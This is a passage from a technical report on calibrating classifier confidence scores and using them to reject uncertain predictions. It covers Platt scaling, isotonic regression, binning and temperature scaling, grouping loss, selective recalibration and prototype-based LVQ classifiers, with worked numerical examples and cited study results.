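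Mixup also softens the targets. It trains the network on blends of two examples, such as 70% of a cat picture and 30% of a dog picture, with a target of 0.7 cat and 0.3 dog. Thulasidasan and colleagues reported in *On Mixup Training* (2019) that this improves calibration. Wen and colleagues found in *Combining Ensembles and Data Augmentation Can Harm Your Calibration* (2021) that it can make calibration worse when the network is part of an ensemble. Mixup and averaging several networks both lower the scores, and together they can lower them too much.

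### Confidence far from the training data

Softer targets and more data of the same kind leave open how a network behaves on inputs unlike any it was trained on. In *Why ReLU Networks Yield High-Confidence Predictions Far Away from the Training Data* (2019), Hein and colleagues proved that ReLU networks, a very common type, give predictions with confidence close to 1 on such inputs. A ReLU network replaces negative internal values with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. It therefore divides the input space into a finite number of regions, and within each region every logit is a linear function of the input.

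If all of an input's values are multiplied by a growing number t, the input moves outwards in a straight line. Since there are only finitely many regions, it eventually enters one that it never leaves, and from then on each logit changes at a constant rate. With two classes whose logits grow by 0.8 and 0.5 per unit of t, the gap between the logits is 0.3t plus a constant. If the constant is zero, the top score is 0.95 at t = 10 and 0.9999 at t = 30. The top score tends to 1 unless two or more logits tie for the fastest growth, which almost never happens.

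Dividing the logits by a constant only delays this, because the gap still grows without limit. The theorem proves that a high score cannot in general be evidence that an input resembles the training data. But it concerns extreme inputs, and real photographs have pixel values within a fixed range, so experiments are needed to find how high the scores will be for an unfamiliar but ordinary photograph.

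### Four standard repairs

For all four repairs, we first set aside labelled examples that the classifier has not seen in training, record its scores on them, and fit a function that turns those scores into better probabilities. We don't reuse the training examples because, if the classifier separates them perfectly, the fitted function will map every score to 0 or 1.

**Platt scaling** was designed for SVMs. It converts an output f into

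P(positive) = 1/(1 + exp(Af + B)),

where A and B are the two numbers that minimize the log loss on the held-out examples. With A = −2 and B = 0, a margin of 1 becomes 0.88 and a margin of −0.5 becomes 0.27. The method assumes that the true relation between output and probability has this S shape. Niculescu-Mizil and Caruana found that it fits SVMs and boosted trees well but is the wrong shape for naive Bayes. To limit overfitting, Platt's version also uses targets slightly short of 0 and 1. With ten positive examples, the target for a positive is 11/12 instead of 1.

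**Isotonic regression** assumes only that a higher score never means a lower probability. It sorts the held-out examples by score and gives each positive example a starting value of 1 and each negative example a 0. Wherever a value is higher than the next one up the list, it pools the two and replaces both with their average, and it repeats this until the values never fall. For six examples with outcomes 0, 1, 0, 1, 1, 1, the result is 0, 0.5, 0.5, 1, 1, 1. The method can correct any distortion that preserves the order of the scores, including that of naive Bayes. With little data, however, its probabilities can be too extreme, as in this example, where it assigns a probability of 1 to the top half of the scores based on only three examples.

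**Histogram binning** sorts the held-out scores into bins and replaces every score in a bin with the share of positive cases in that bin. If correct predictions count as positive cases, all six scores between 0.8 and 1.0 in the earlier example would become 0.83. The method assumes that the true rate varies little within a bin, and each bin needs enough examples to estimate that rate. With 100 examples and a true rate of 0.8, the estimate has a standard error of 0.04. Fifteen bins of that size would require 1,500 examples.

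**Temperature scaling**, which Guo and colleagues proposed for networks with any number of classes, divides all the logits by a single number T before the softmax. T is the value that minimizes the log loss on the held-out examples. With T = 2, the logits 2, 1 and 0 become 1, 0.5 and 0, and the top score falls from 0.67 to 0.51. A T below 1 raises the top score. The predicted label never changes, because dividing by a positive number leaves the largest logit the largest. The method applies the same correction to every input, so it cannot fully correct a network that is overconfident about dogs and underconfident about cats.

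Guo and colleagues tested these methods on image and text networks. The table gives the ECE for some of them, computed with 15 bins. Matrix scaling is a more flexible version of temperature scaling that multiplies the logits by a fitted matrix.

| Network and task | No repair | Histogram binning | Isotonic regression | Temperature scaling | Matrix scaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-110, photographs in 100 classes | 0.165 | 0.027 | 0.050 | 0.013 | 0.255 |
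| ResNet-50, 200 bird species | 0.092 | 0.043 | 0.052 | 0.019 | 0.211 |
| ResNet-152, photographs in 1,000 classes | 0.055 | 0.044 | 0.048 | 0.019 | did not converge |
| Averaging network, news in 20 categories | 0.080 | 0.036 | 0.055 | 0.041 | 0.091 |
| TreeLSTM, positive and negative film reviews | 0.066 | 0.019 | 0.017 | 0.018 | 0.018 |

The method that fits a single number did best on all the image tasks in the table, which suggests that most of these networks' miscalibration was uniform overconfidence. Matrix scaling failed when there were many classes because it fits too many numbers for the data available. With 100 classes, it fits 10,100 numbers to a held-out set of 5,000 images.

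Isotonic regression and histogram binning are also harder to apply when there are many classes, because they are methods for two-class problems. The usual extension treats each class as a separate yes-or-no problem. *Confidence Calibration of Classifiers with Many Classes* (2024) points out that, with 25,000 held-out images in 1,000 classes, each of these problems has about 25 positive examples. Correcting each class separately can also change the predicted label. The paper proposes fitting a single correction that estimates the probability that the predicted label is right, which uses all 25,000 images and leaves the labels unchanged.

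### How much held-out data the repairs need

Niculescu-Mizil and Caruana varied the number of held-out examples from 32 to 8,192. Platt scaling gave a lower squared error than isotonic regression for all nine kinds of classifier they compared when there were fewer than roughly 200 to 1,000 examples. With 1,000 or more, isotonic regression was always at least as good. For classifiers that were already well calibrated, such as their neural networks, neither method helped much, and fitting on a small held-out set made the scores worse.

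A recent simulation confirms that recalibrating on too few cases can make predictions worse. Ebrahim (2026), in *Tabular foundation models are not a shortcut to calibrated clinical risk prediction*, generated artificial patients whose true risks were known, so predictions could be compared with the risks themselves and not just with outcomes. In one scenario, 500 patients were available to develop the model and 10% had the event being predicted. The average distance between the predicted and true risks was 0.015 for TabPFN-3.5, a neural network pretrained to make predictions from tables. It rose to 0.035 after Platt-type recalibration fitted to 100 further patients. With 500 patients for recalibration, the error stayed about the same or fell slightly. Isotonic regression did worst with both 100 and 500 patients.

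The number of held-out examples needed to recalibrate a classifier depends on how many of them have the rarer outcome. Still, a hundred examples looks too few to improve a classifier whose scores are already roughly right, and a thousand is a sensible minimum for isotonic regression. Temperature scaling should need fewer than the other methods because it fits only one number, but Guo and colleagues tested it with several hundred to 25,000 examples, so their results don't show the minimum it needs.

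### Image classifiers since 2017

Guo and colleagues' results suggested that image networks would become less calibrated as they became larger and more accurate. Minderer and colleagues tested 180 models from 16 families on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, and found that this trend had not continued. Vision Transformers and MLP-Mixers, which unlike ResNets don't use convolutions, were both more accurate and better calibrated than the older networks, and they were still better calibrated after temperature scaling. Within most families, larger models were slightly worse calibrated, but differences in size didn't explain the gaps between families. Increasing the number of pretraining images 300-fold had no consistent effect on calibration.

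Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner (2025), in *Beyond Overconfidence*, found the opposite error in newer models, which were right more often than their scores implied. They compared three newer designs (ConvNeXt, BEiT and EVA) with three older ones. On ImageNet, ConvNeXt was right 86.2% of the time with an ECE of 0.094, and a Vision Transformer was right 81.8% of the time with an ECE of 0.038. Temperature scaling reduced ConvNeXt's ECE to 0.016 and the Vision Transformer's to 0.021, so most of the difference was again a uniform error that one number could correct.

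Hekler and colleagues did not isolate the cause. They mention heavy pretraining, data augmentation and regularization, which would fit the effects of label smoothing and mixup on scores. Their tests on four kinds of medical image are also evidence against underconfidence being a property of the designs themselves. After they retrained the models on these smaller datasets, ConvNeXt and ResNet were more accurate and better calibrated than the transformers, and the models with more errors were again worse calibrated. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), a broad survey, still describes neural networks as usually overconfident. It is safest to assume that an unfamiliar image model's scores are off by several percentage points, but the direction has to be measured.

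### When the images change

Calibration generally gets worse when the inputs differ from the training data. *Temperature Scaling Is Not Enough* (2026) credits Ovadia and colleagues with showing that this can happen even when classifiers keep some of their accuracy. Minderer and colleagues found that calibration also worsened on photographs with added blur, noise and other damage, but more slowly for Vision Transformers and MLP-Mixers, and for the larger models in most families.

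For underconfident models, the gap between mean score and accuracy can instead shrink on harder images. Suppose a model has a mean score of 0.78 and an accuracy of 0.87 on ordinary images, a gap of 0.09. On harder images its mean score falls to 0.70, but its accuracy falls more, to 0.72. The gap shrinks to 0.02, although the model is much less accurate. Now suppose the scores had first been adjusted to average 0.87 on ordinary images, and the adjusted scores average 0.80 on the harder ones. The gap there is 0.08, and it is more dangerous because the scores now overstate the model's accuracy.

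These numbers are invented, but Hekler and colleagues measured the same pattern. On a new set of test photographs collected in the same way as ImageNet's, the newer models' ECE fell by 0.022 to 0.037, while the older models' ECE rose by 0.016 to 0.051. For EVA, temperature scaling fitted on ordinary images increased the ECE by 0.034 at the worst level of image damage. A correction fitted to one set of data may not hold for other data, and correcting a model that happened to be underconfident may remove some of its protection against overconfidence when the data change.

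Testing on artificially damaged images is only a rough guide to what happens when a hospital buys a new scanner. Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?*, trained 420 models for eight tasks in which the data changed in realistic ways, including different scanners, tissue stains, patient populations and places. Models that started from large pretrained networks were better calibrated than those trained from scratch, on both familiar and changed data. Among models trained from scratch and not recalibrated afterward, combining label smoothing with a loss term that rewards more evenly spread probabilities gave the lowest ECE on changed data for seven of the eight tasks. Neither technique was as consistent alone.

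The most useful repair for a single model came from Roschewitz and colleagues, who added pictures of textures unrelated to the task to the held-out set before fitting the temperature. About one texture for every ten ordinary images worked well, and calibration on changed data improved across all the datasets, probably because unfamiliar pictures raise the fitted temperature and so lower all the scores. That would also explain why calibration on familiar data often got worse. For ensembles of three models, adding textures hurt calibration more than it helped, and it was better to apply ordinary temperature scaling to each member before averaging.

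### Text classifiers

The evidence on current text classifiers is thinner and comes mostly from papers on other topics. It shows mostly low calibration errors for BERT-type networks on two-class tasks. *Error Detection for PET/CT Radiology Reports* (2026) tested whether such networks could spot inconsistencies in scan reports. Those with six or more layers had an ECE of 0.027 to 0.033, but a four-layer version had 0.165. In *Linear Probing Provides Robust and Efficient Detection of Machine-Generated Text* (2026), the ECE of RoBERTa, a close relative of BERT, ranged from 0.002 on news to 0.033 on Yelp reviews.

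Low ECEs like these can be misleading. In the study of scan reports, all but the smallest network placed 80% to 98% of their scores in the lowest or highest of ten bins, so the ECE mainly measures whether near-certain predictions are right and gives very little information about a score of 0.7. An accurate classifier can also easily have a low ECE. If 99% of its labels are right and every score is 1, its ECE is only 0.01.

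The training objective also affects how well scores match accuracy. *Team DACTYL at PAN 2026* (2026) describes a large text network trained to detect AI-written text by optimizing the ranking of examples directly, with no term that rewards accurate probabilities. The best temperature for correcting its scores afterwards was about 2.15, which lowers a score of 0.99 to 0.89. A later section covers further problems with using large language models as classifiers.

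### Tabular classifiers

For data in tables, the main change since 2005 is the arrival of tabular foundation models such as TabPFN. These are neural networks pretrained on a very large number of artificial tables. They take in a new table's labelled rows and predict the remaining rows without further training. *TabReliBench* (Zhao, Guo and colleagues, 2026) compared eleven of them with boosted trees and other established methods on 160 datasets. All but one had a better average rank on ECE than every established method. Ranks do not show how large the differences are, but *TabTune* (2025) reports an ECE below 0.05 for TabPFN and often above 0.08 for ensemble methods.

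TabPFN's calibration advantage is partly due to comparing it with classifiers that had not been recalibrated. *TabPFN beyond Tabular Data* (2026) applied TabPFN to numerical summaries of images, text and audio. TabPFN ranked best on expected calibration error (ECE), but temperature scaling brought the other classifiers level with uncalibrated TabPFN. Recalibrating TabPFN too gave the lowest ECE.

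Ebrahim's simulation compares TabPFN-3.5 with a stronger baseline, a form of logistic regression adapted to small samples. TabPFN-3.5's predicted risks were about as close to the true risks as the baseline's in 44 of 48 scenarios and closer in the other 4, all of which had only 200 patients and an event rate of 3%. At that event rate, even with 3,000 patients, each method's predictions met a fixed set of criteria for closeness to the true risks in only 35% to 50% of samples.

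Another foundation model, TabICLv2, stopped improving as the samples grew. Its developers had set the softmax temperature to 0.9, which makes every prediction more extreme. In the scenarios where Ebrahim changed it to 1.0, the gap between the model's predictions and the true risks with 3,000 patients shrank by up to about half. On four real clinical datasets, none of the models stayed calibrated when the event's frequency differed between the old and new populations. Refitting the scores on 500 local patients largely restored calibration.

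## Does better calibration lead to better rejection?

Better calibration often doesn't lead to better rejection. Recalibrating a classifier improves rejection only if it moves wrong predictions down the confidence ranking, and many recalibration methods don't change the ranking. Histogram binning usually makes the ranking worse. Temperature scaling improves it for many recent image networks but does little or nothing for others.

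Galil, Dabbah and El-Yaniv (2023), in *What Can We Learn from the Selective Prediction and Uncertainty Estimation Performance*, use two invented models to show that a model can be well calibrated but rank its predictions badly, or the reverse. Both models predict whether a share price will rise, fall or stay the same. Model A is right 95% of the time and gives every prediction a score of 0.95. Model B is right 40% of the time, and gives each correct prediction a score of 0.6 and each wrong one a score of 0.4.

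Model A is perfectly calibrated, so its ECE is 0. Model B's correct predictions all score 0.6 and its wrong ones all score 0.4. Accuracy is 1 in the first group and 0 in the second, so score and accuracy differ by 0.4 in both, and the ECE is 0.4. Yet model B is better for rejection. Its correct predictions all score above its wrong ones, so its AUROC is 1. Model A's scores are all the same, so its AUROC is 0.5.

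| Measure | Model A | Model B | Better model |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECE | 0 | 0.40 | A |
| Log loss | 0.23 | 0.93 | A |
| Brier score | 0.10 | 0.54 | A |
| AURC | 0.05 | 0.23 | A |
| AUROC | 0.5 | 1 | B |

The log loss and Brier score assume that each model splits the remaining probability evenly between the other two labels. (Galil and colleagues give model B an AURC of 0.12, but averaging its error rate over all levels of coverage gives 0.23. Model A has the lower value either way.)

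An investor who is allowed to skip trades can reject every prediction that model B scores at 0.4 and never make a wrong trade. Using model B with this threshold of 0.5 leads to 0.6 rejections per prediction and no errors, while accepting everything from model A leads to 0.05 errors per prediction. Model B is therefore cheaper if an error costs more than 12 times as much as a rejection.

Model B is also much easier to fix. A few labelled examples would show that its scores of 0.6 and 0.4 should be 1 and 0, and changing them would reduce its ECE to 0 and keep its AUROC at 1. Model A gives every input the same score, so no function of that score can improve its ranking.

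Real networks show a milder form of this. Galil and colleagues compared the image network EfficientNet-V2-XL with ViT-B/32-SAM, a small Vision Transformer. The EfficientNet had higher accuracy on ImageNet and a better AURC, but no threshold raised its selective accuracy above 95%. The transformer's selective accuracy exceeded 95% at every coverage below 50%.

### Corrections that keep the order

If a correction is a strictly increasing function of the score, we can adjust the threshold to accept and reject the same inputs as before, as we did with the cubed posteriors in the section on Chow's rule. AURC and AUROC therefore stay the same, however much the ECE falls.

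Platt scaling is a correction of this kind as long as higher outputs get higher probabilities. Temperature scaling is too when there are two classes. In *Confidence Calibration of Classifiers with Many Classes*, Le Coz and colleagues applied beta calibration, which fits a more flexible increasing curve, to the score of the predicted label alone. The AUROC of a ResNet-50 on ImageNet was 0.805 both before and after.

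Histogram binning, by contrast, gives every score in a bin the same value. If we fit five equal-width bins to the ten predictions from the start of the report, the six highest scores all become 0.83 and the other four all become 0.50. The ECE on those same predictions falls from 0.10 to zero, but the AUROC also falls, from 0.76 to 0.69, counting each tied pair as half. Unless we break ties at random, the only coverages we can choose are 60% and 100%. Before binning, we could accept just the top three predictions and make no errors.

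Isotonic regression also creates ties wherever it pools neighbouring scores, but it usually leaves many more distinct values than binning. The table gives averages for two families of ImageNet networks that Le Coz and colleagues tested. They fitted isotonic regression and binning only to the predicted label's score.

| Correction | ECE, ResNets | AUROC, ResNets | ECE, ConvNeXts | AUROC, ConvNeXts |
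|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.153 | 0.842 | 0.165 | 0.823 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.027 | 0.859 | 0.037 | 0.852 |
| Isotonic regression | 0.008 | 0.841 | 0.008 | 0.823 |
| Histogram binning | 0.006 | 0.836 | 0.005 | 0.818 |

Binning gave the best calibration but the worst ranking. It lowered the AUROC of all 26 ImageNet networks in the study, usually by less than one percentage point. The loss was much larger for some other classifiers, such as a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10 (a set of small photographs in ten classes), whose AUROC fell from 0.921 to 0.847. An accurate network gives most of its predictions scores near 1, so grouping the scores into a few bins can easily erase the small differences that separate its right answers from its wrong ones.

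A system can use both columns by rejecting on the original score and showing users the binned value for the predictions it accepts. Ties among the binned values then don't affect which predictions it rejects, because it doesn't use those values to rank them.

### How temperature scaling can change the order

Dividing the logits by a temperature T never changes the predicted label, but it can change the order of two inputs. Let g_j be the gap between the largest logit and the logit of rival class j. The top score is then

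1 / (1 + Σ exp(−g_j/T)),

where the sum runs over all the rivals. With two classes there is only one rival, so the input with the larger gap has the higher score at every temperature. With three or more classes, the score also depends on how many rivals there are and how far behind they lie.

A hypothetical network with eleven classes classifies two photographs. For the first, the second-highest logit is 1 below the highest, and the other nine are low enough to ignore. For the second, the other ten logits are all 3 below the highest.

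| Temperature | Score with one close rival | Score with ten distant rivals |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.62 | 0.31 |
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.67 |
| 0.5 | 0.88 | 0.98 |

The first photograph has the higher score at a temperature of 1, but the second has the higher score at 0.5. The scores are equal when exp(−1/T) = 10 exp(−3/T), which gives T = 2/log 10, or about 0.87.

Lowering the temperature makes the closest rival class matter more and distant ones matter less. As T approaches zero, the ranking of predictions approaches a ranking by the gap between the two largest logits, and as T grows very large, it approaches a ranking by the average gap between the largest logit and all the others. Neither ranking is better in principle, because ten distant rivals might reflect real doubt or might be a by-product of training unrelated to whether the label is right.

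Temperature scaling can reorder many inputs, because moving the temperature from 1 to its fitted value swaps every pair whose confidence scores cross at a temperature in between. In the tests by Le Coz and colleagues, it raised the AUROC of the ResNet-50 on ImageNet from 0.805 to 0.859, so at least 5.4% of all pairs of a correct and a wrong prediction must have changed places. In *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, Rabanser and Papernot expect this effect to be very small, with few inputs affected. They reason that two inputs swap places only at isolated temperatures, but that doesn't limit how many different pairs swap over a range of temperatures.

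### Why the published results conflict

Galil and colleagues tested 523 pretrained ImageNet classifiers and found that temperature scaling improved AUROC for most of them, as well as ECE. The exceptions followed a pattern. Networks with a fitted temperature below 1 tended to gain, and those with a fitted temperature above 1 tended to get worse. A temperature below 1 raises the top scores, so the networks that gained were mostly underconfident ones. (The section on deep networks looks at why underconfidence and poor ranking go together, and at a related repair that normalizes the logits.)

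The results of Le Coz and colleagues fit this pattern. Temperature scaling raised AUROC for 23 of their 26 ImageNet networks, most of which were underconfident. The ResNet-50, which was severely underconfident, gained the most. On CIFAR-100, none of their four conventional networks improved, and three lost up to 0.1 percentage points.

Rabanser and Papernot also worked with CIFAR-100, which probably explains much of their disagreement with Galil and colleagues. They trained a small convolutional network, a ResNet-18 and a WideResNet-50, and repeated each experiment with five random seeds. Temperature scaling consistently lowered the ECE but left the quality of rejection almost unchanged. An ensemble of five networks improved both, and gave the largest gains in rejection. They found the same on CIFAR-10 and on a dataset of car models. An ensemble can reorder predictions far more freely than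 temperature scaling can, because its members may agree on one input and disagree on another that a single network gave the same score.

Other researchers report that calibration can make rejection worse. *Rethinking Confidence Calibration for Failure Prediction* (Zhu, Cheng and colleagues, 2022) found that popular calibration methods either did not change how well confidence scores separate right predictions from wrong ones or made the separation worse. *Revisiting Confidence Estimation* (2024) extends the finding to many methods for detecting outliers, and covers both corrections applied after training and changes to the training process.

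Changing how a network is trained can harm the ranking of its predictions more than correcting its scores afterwards, because it alters the network and all its logits. Suppose an ordinary network gives one easy correct prediction a score of 0.99, one hard correct prediction 0.93 and one error 0.90. Training that discourages high scores might instead give them 0.92, 0.80 and 0.82. The mean score falls from 0.94 to 0.85, closer to the accuracy of 0.67, but the error now ranks above a correct prediction. This invented example shows only that calibration can improve while the ranking gets worse.

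The remedy in both papers is to train the network towards flat minima, which are weight settings where small changes hardly affect the training loss. According to *Revisiting Confidence Estimation*, this lowers the scores of wrong predictions while keeping the scores of correct ones high. A method that lowered both sets of scores by similar amounts could reduce overconfidence just as well, but it wouldn't help anyone decide which predictions to reject.

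A correction that treats classes differently can also change the order of predictions, for better or worse. Vector scaling, for example, fits a separate factor for each class's logit. In Le Coz and colleagues' ImageNet results, it raised AUROC for all four ConvNeXts and lowered it for four of the five Vision Transformers. Rabanser and Papernot nonetheless cite their work as showing that vector scaling consistently lowers AUROC, and advise against it. Vector scaling can also change the predicted labels, so comparing AUROC before and after doesn't hold the classifier fixed.

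Temperature scaling could hardly have helped in one study of medical images. In *Rethinking Uncertainty in Segmentation*, Maganti (2026) trained a network to label each pixel of a retinal photograph as blood vessel or background, and deferred the most uncertain pixels to a human. Maganti measured uncertainty from repeated predictions for the same image, using either 30 predictions with parts of the network switched off at random (Monte Carlo dropout) or predictions on six flipped or rotated copies (test-time augmentation).

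Temperature scaling left the AUROC unchanged at 0.722 for dropout and 0.881 for augmentation. The reported ECE rose slightly, from 0.035 to 0.043 and 0.039 respectively, although another passage of the paper gives even smaller changes. The ECE was already low, and the temperature is fitted to minimize the log loss, which does not necessarily minimize the ECE. Galil and colleagues also found that temperature scaling raised the ECE of some of their networks.

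Maganti says AUROC did not change because temperature scaling preserves order. With two classes, this is true of the top score, but not always of the disagreement between repeated predictions if one rescales each prediction before measuring the disagreement. Suppose two predictions are 0.50 and 0.60 for one pixel, and 0.90 and 0.99 for another. The first pair is further apart. At a temperature of 2, the pairs become 0.50 and 0.55, and 0.75 and 0.91, so the second pair is now further apart. Maganti applied the temperature to the final probabilities, which left the uncertainty values unchanged. The study is therefore weak evidence about calibration in general. It does show that changing the certainty measure helped more than temperature scaling did, since replacing dropout with augmentation raised AUROC by 0.16.

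Comparisons between networks also give mixed results. Across the 523 classifiers of Galil and colleagues, those with a lower ECE tended to have a higher AUROC, with a rank correlation of −0.44. The correlation was −0.74 for 33 ResNets but +0.76 for 28 networks of the XCiT design. The better-calibrated XCiTs were therefore generally worse at ranking, and one chosen for its low ECE would probably have been among the less useful for rejection.

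### How much could a better order achieve?

Recalibration can improve rejection only by improving the order in which predictions are rejected. Rabanser and Papernot measure how much a better order could achieve by comparing each classifier with a perfect ordering, which rejects every wrong prediction before any correct one. For a classifier with accuracy a, a perfect ordering gives a selective accuracy of 1 at coverages up to a, and a/c at any higher coverage c. They call the shortfall in selective accuracy the selective classification gap. The ten predictions have an accuracy of 0.7, so a perfect ordering would give a selective accuracy of 1 at a coverage of 70%. The actual figure is 0.86, so the gap is 0.14. Averaged over all coverages, the gap is the actual AURC minus the AURC of a perfect ordering, or 0.153 − 0.065 = 0.088.

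They prove that the gap is no larger than the sum of three terms:

- Bayes noise, the average chance of error that even the best possible classifier would have on the accepted inputs.
- Approximation error, which measures how far the actual classifier is from the best possible one on those inputs.
- Ranking error, the accuracy lost by accepting different inputs from those with the highest q(x), the probability that the classifier's label is right.

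For measurements on a finite test set, they add one term for chance variation and another for practical problems such as imperfect training and changes in the data.

The sum is an upper bound on the gap, so we can't read its terms as shares of the gap. Take the four equally common types of input from the section on Chow's rule, with maximum posteriors of 0.99, 0.90, 0.70 and 0.55, and a classifier that always picks the most probable class. Suppose a poor certainty measure accepts the first and third types. The selective accuracy is 84.5%, and a perfect ordering would give 100% at this coverage, so the gap is 15.5 percentage points. The noise term is also 15.5 points, the average of 1% and 30%. The ranking term is 10 points, because accepting the first two types would have given 94.5%. The approximation term is zero. The bound is therefore 25.5 points, 10 points above the gap, because accepting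 the third type increases both the noise term and the ranking term.

An earlier step in the proof splits the gap exactly into two parts. The first is the ranking error, which is 10 points here. The second is the 5.5 points that remain when predictions are ordered by q(x), and no certainty measure that uses the same inputs could remove them for this classifier. Recalibration can reduce only the ranking error. If a clinic sees a large gap, a better score might therefore not close it, because some of the errors may be unpredictable from the images.

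### Calibrated scores that mix easy and hard inputs

A calibrated score can still rank predictions badly because calibration only concerns averages. Suppose a classifier gives a score of 0.8 to equal numbers of day and night photographs. Its labels are right 99% of the time for the day photographs and 61% of the time for the night ones. The average is 80%, so the score is perfectly calibrated, but it doesn't show that accuracy is much lower at night. The loss from this kind of mixing is called the grouping loss.

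We can measure it by comparing each score with the outcome, coded as 1 for a right label and 0 for a wrong one. Let s be the score and c(s) the accuracy of all predictions with that score. The average squared difference between score and outcome is then the sum of three averages:

(s − c(s))² + (c(s) − q(x))² + q(x)(1 − q(x)).

The first term is the miscalibration, the second is the grouping loss, and the third is the part that can't be predicted from the input. In the example, the total of 0.16 consists of zero miscalibration, a grouping loss of 0.19², or 0.036, and an unpredictable part of 0.124. Unlike the terms of Rabanser and Papernot's bound, these three add up exactly.

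The grouping loss leads to worse rejection decisions here. If the penalty is 4 for an error and 1 for a rejection, Chow's threshold is 0.75, so the rule accepts all the photographs, with an average penalty of 0.80. With a score equal to q(x), the rule would accept the daytime photographs and reject the others, with an average penalty of 0.52.

A strictly increasing correction changes the miscalibration term but not the grouping loss, because the same inputs still share the same scores. Binning usually lowers the miscalibration term, but it never lowers the grouping loss and can raise it, because it makes more inputs share a score. If both terms are zero, the score equals q(x) and is ideal for rejection. The ECE estimates the size of the miscalibration and doesn't measure the grouping loss. With the same scores and accuracy, Model A from the start of this section could have a large grouping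 loss, if some of its predictions are far more likely to be wrong than others, or none, if each has the same 5% chance of being wrong.

One way to look for grouping loss is to train a second model to predict the first one's mistakes. Rabanser and Papernot did this with a small network that took the internal features of a ResNet-18 as input. They measured how much better it predicted errors than the classifier's own score did, and how that advantage changed during training. On CIFAR-10 the advantage hardly grew. On CIFAR-100 it stayed near zero for the ensemble but grew considerably for the ordinary score, both before and after temperature scaling, so the features contained information about likely errors that the score had lost. On the dataset of car models, the second model's advantage was small only for the ensemble.

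This test can't completely separate grouping loss from miscalibration, because a second model would also gain by correcting scores that are too high or too low on average. But the advantage remained after temperature scaling, which had already removed much of that error.

Multicalibration, a stricter kind of calibration, addresses this problem by requiring scores to match accuracy within each of many groups of inputs as well as overall. In the example, a score calibrated separately for day and night would be 0.99 for one and 0.61 for the other. Rabanser and Papernot cite a 2025 result by Gollakota and colleagues showing that if a second model can predict the classifier's errors substantially better than the classifier's own score can, the classifier must be miscalibrated on some group that the second model can identify, and that the reverse also holds. It is hard to choose groups that matter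 and still have enough labelled examples in each. A later section covers groups that are regions of the input space.

### Calibrating only the accepted predictions

Recalibration can make the scores of accepted predictions more useful even if it doesn't change which predictions a system accepts. A doctor who receives an accepted label may also want to know how likely it is to be right. The scores of rejected predictions don't matter to her, and including them when fitting the correction can make the scores she sees less accurate. Selective recalibration therefore fits the correction only to accepted predictions.

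Suppose a two-class network makes 1,000 predictions on held-out data. The system accepts 600 of them, all with a logit gap of 3 and therefore a score of 0.95, and 90% of these are right. It rejects the other 400, all with a logit gap of 1 and a score of 0.73, and 80% of these are right. The accepted scores are too high and the rejected scores are too low, so no single temperature can correct both.

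| Predictions used to fit the temperature | Fitted temperature | Score of accepted predictions | Their accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 1 | 0.95 | 0.90 |
| All 1,000 | 1.21 | 0.92 | 0.90 |
| The 600 accepted | 1.37 | 0.90 | 0.90 |

The system should apply its threshold to the original scores and correct them afterwards. If it later moves the threshold, it will accept a different mix of predictions and need a new temperature. Fitting the temperature to fewer examples also makes it less certain, especially when coverage is low.

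A more ambitious version learns the rejection rule and the correction together, so that it accepts inputs on which a simple correction works well. For a network that is overconfident about dogs and underconfident about cats, it might reject most of the dogs and fit one temperature to the cats. The accepted scores would then be accurate, but the rule would have rejected many dogs that the network had labeled correctly, because their scores were hard to correct. It could also keep a cat whose label has a 55% chance of being right, as long as its score is 0.55. A system that rejects predictions to avoid errors also needs a limit on selective risk.

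## How do distance-based scores compare with probabilities in prototype classifiers?

Distance-based scores can work about as well as estimated probabilities for choosing which predictions to reject, at least when the system rejects no more than about a quarter of its inputs. But they are not probabilities, and recalibrating the best-known one, relative similarity (RelSim), cannot make it rank inputs in the same order as a posterior. The two differ most on unusual inputs. As an input moves away from all the prototypes, RelSim falls, while the estimated posterior of a simple probabilistic model usually rises towards 1.

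### Learning vector quantization

A nearest-neighbour classifier keeps all its training examples and gives a new input the label of the closest one. Learning vector quantization (LVQ), which Kohonen proposed in the 1980s, keeps only a few labelled prototypes, often one per class, and learns their positions. Each input gets the label of its nearest prototype, so all inputs in the region closest to a given prototype, called its Voronoi cell, get the same label. Prototypes are points in the same space as the data, so if the inputs are sets of blood values, a doctor can read the prototypes as typical patients.

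Kohonen's training method was a rule of thumb. Sato and Yamada replaced it in 1995 with generalized LVQ (GLVQ), which minimizes an explicit cost,

E = Σ Φ((d⁺ − d⁻)/(d⁺ + d⁻)).

The sum runs over the training examples. Here, d⁺ is the distance to the nearest prototype of the correct class, d⁻ is the distance to the nearest prototype of any other class, and Φ is an increasing function, such as the identity. The fraction is negative if the classifier labels the example correctly. With two classes, the fraction equals −RelSim when the prediction is correct and +RelSim when it is wrong, so training raises RelSim on correct predictions and lowers it on wrong ones.

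Each training step moves the nearest correct prototype towards an example and the nearest wrong one away from it. Suppose the prototypes of classes A and B are at 0 and 1 on a line, and an example of class A is at 1/3. LVQ usually uses squared distances. Here they are 1/9 and 4/9, so the fraction is −0.6. With a step size of 0.01, A's prototype moves to 0.019 and B's to 1.010, and the fraction falls to −0.645.

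The usual distance gives every feature the same weight, although some may have nothing to do with the class. Generalized matrix LVQ (GMLVQ) therefore learns the distance as well,

d(w, x) = (x − w)ᵀ Λ (x − w),

where w is a prototype and Λ is a matrix of weights. If Λ has 0.9 and 0.1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, a difference of 1 in the first feature counts nine times as much as the same difference in the second. Entries off the diagonal let the distance depend on combinations of features. A localized version, LGMLVQ, learns a separate matrix for each prototype, which allows curved boundaries between the cells.

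None of these methods estimates a probability. Robust soft LVQ (RSLVQ) does, by treating each prototype as the centre of a normal distribution with variance σ² in every direction. If each class has one prototype and all the prototypes are equally likely to produce an input, the estimated posterior of class A is

exp(−d_A/2σ²) / Σ exp(−d_j/2σ²),

where d_A is the squared distance to A's prototype and the sum runs over all prototypes. This is a softmax whose logits are −d_j/2σ². RSLVQ chooses the prototypes that minimize the log loss, which, as with neural networks, doesn't guarantee accurate probabilities. Fischer (2016), in *Rejection and Online Learning with Prototype-based Classifiers in Adaptive Metrical Spaces*, a doctoral thesis, warns that it is often unclear how close such estimates come to the true posteriors, especially when the aim of training is accurate labels.

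### Six certainty measures

The main comparisons use six measures. From here on, d⁺ is again the distance to the nearest prototype of any class, w⁺ is that prototype, and w⁻ is the nearest prototype with a different label.

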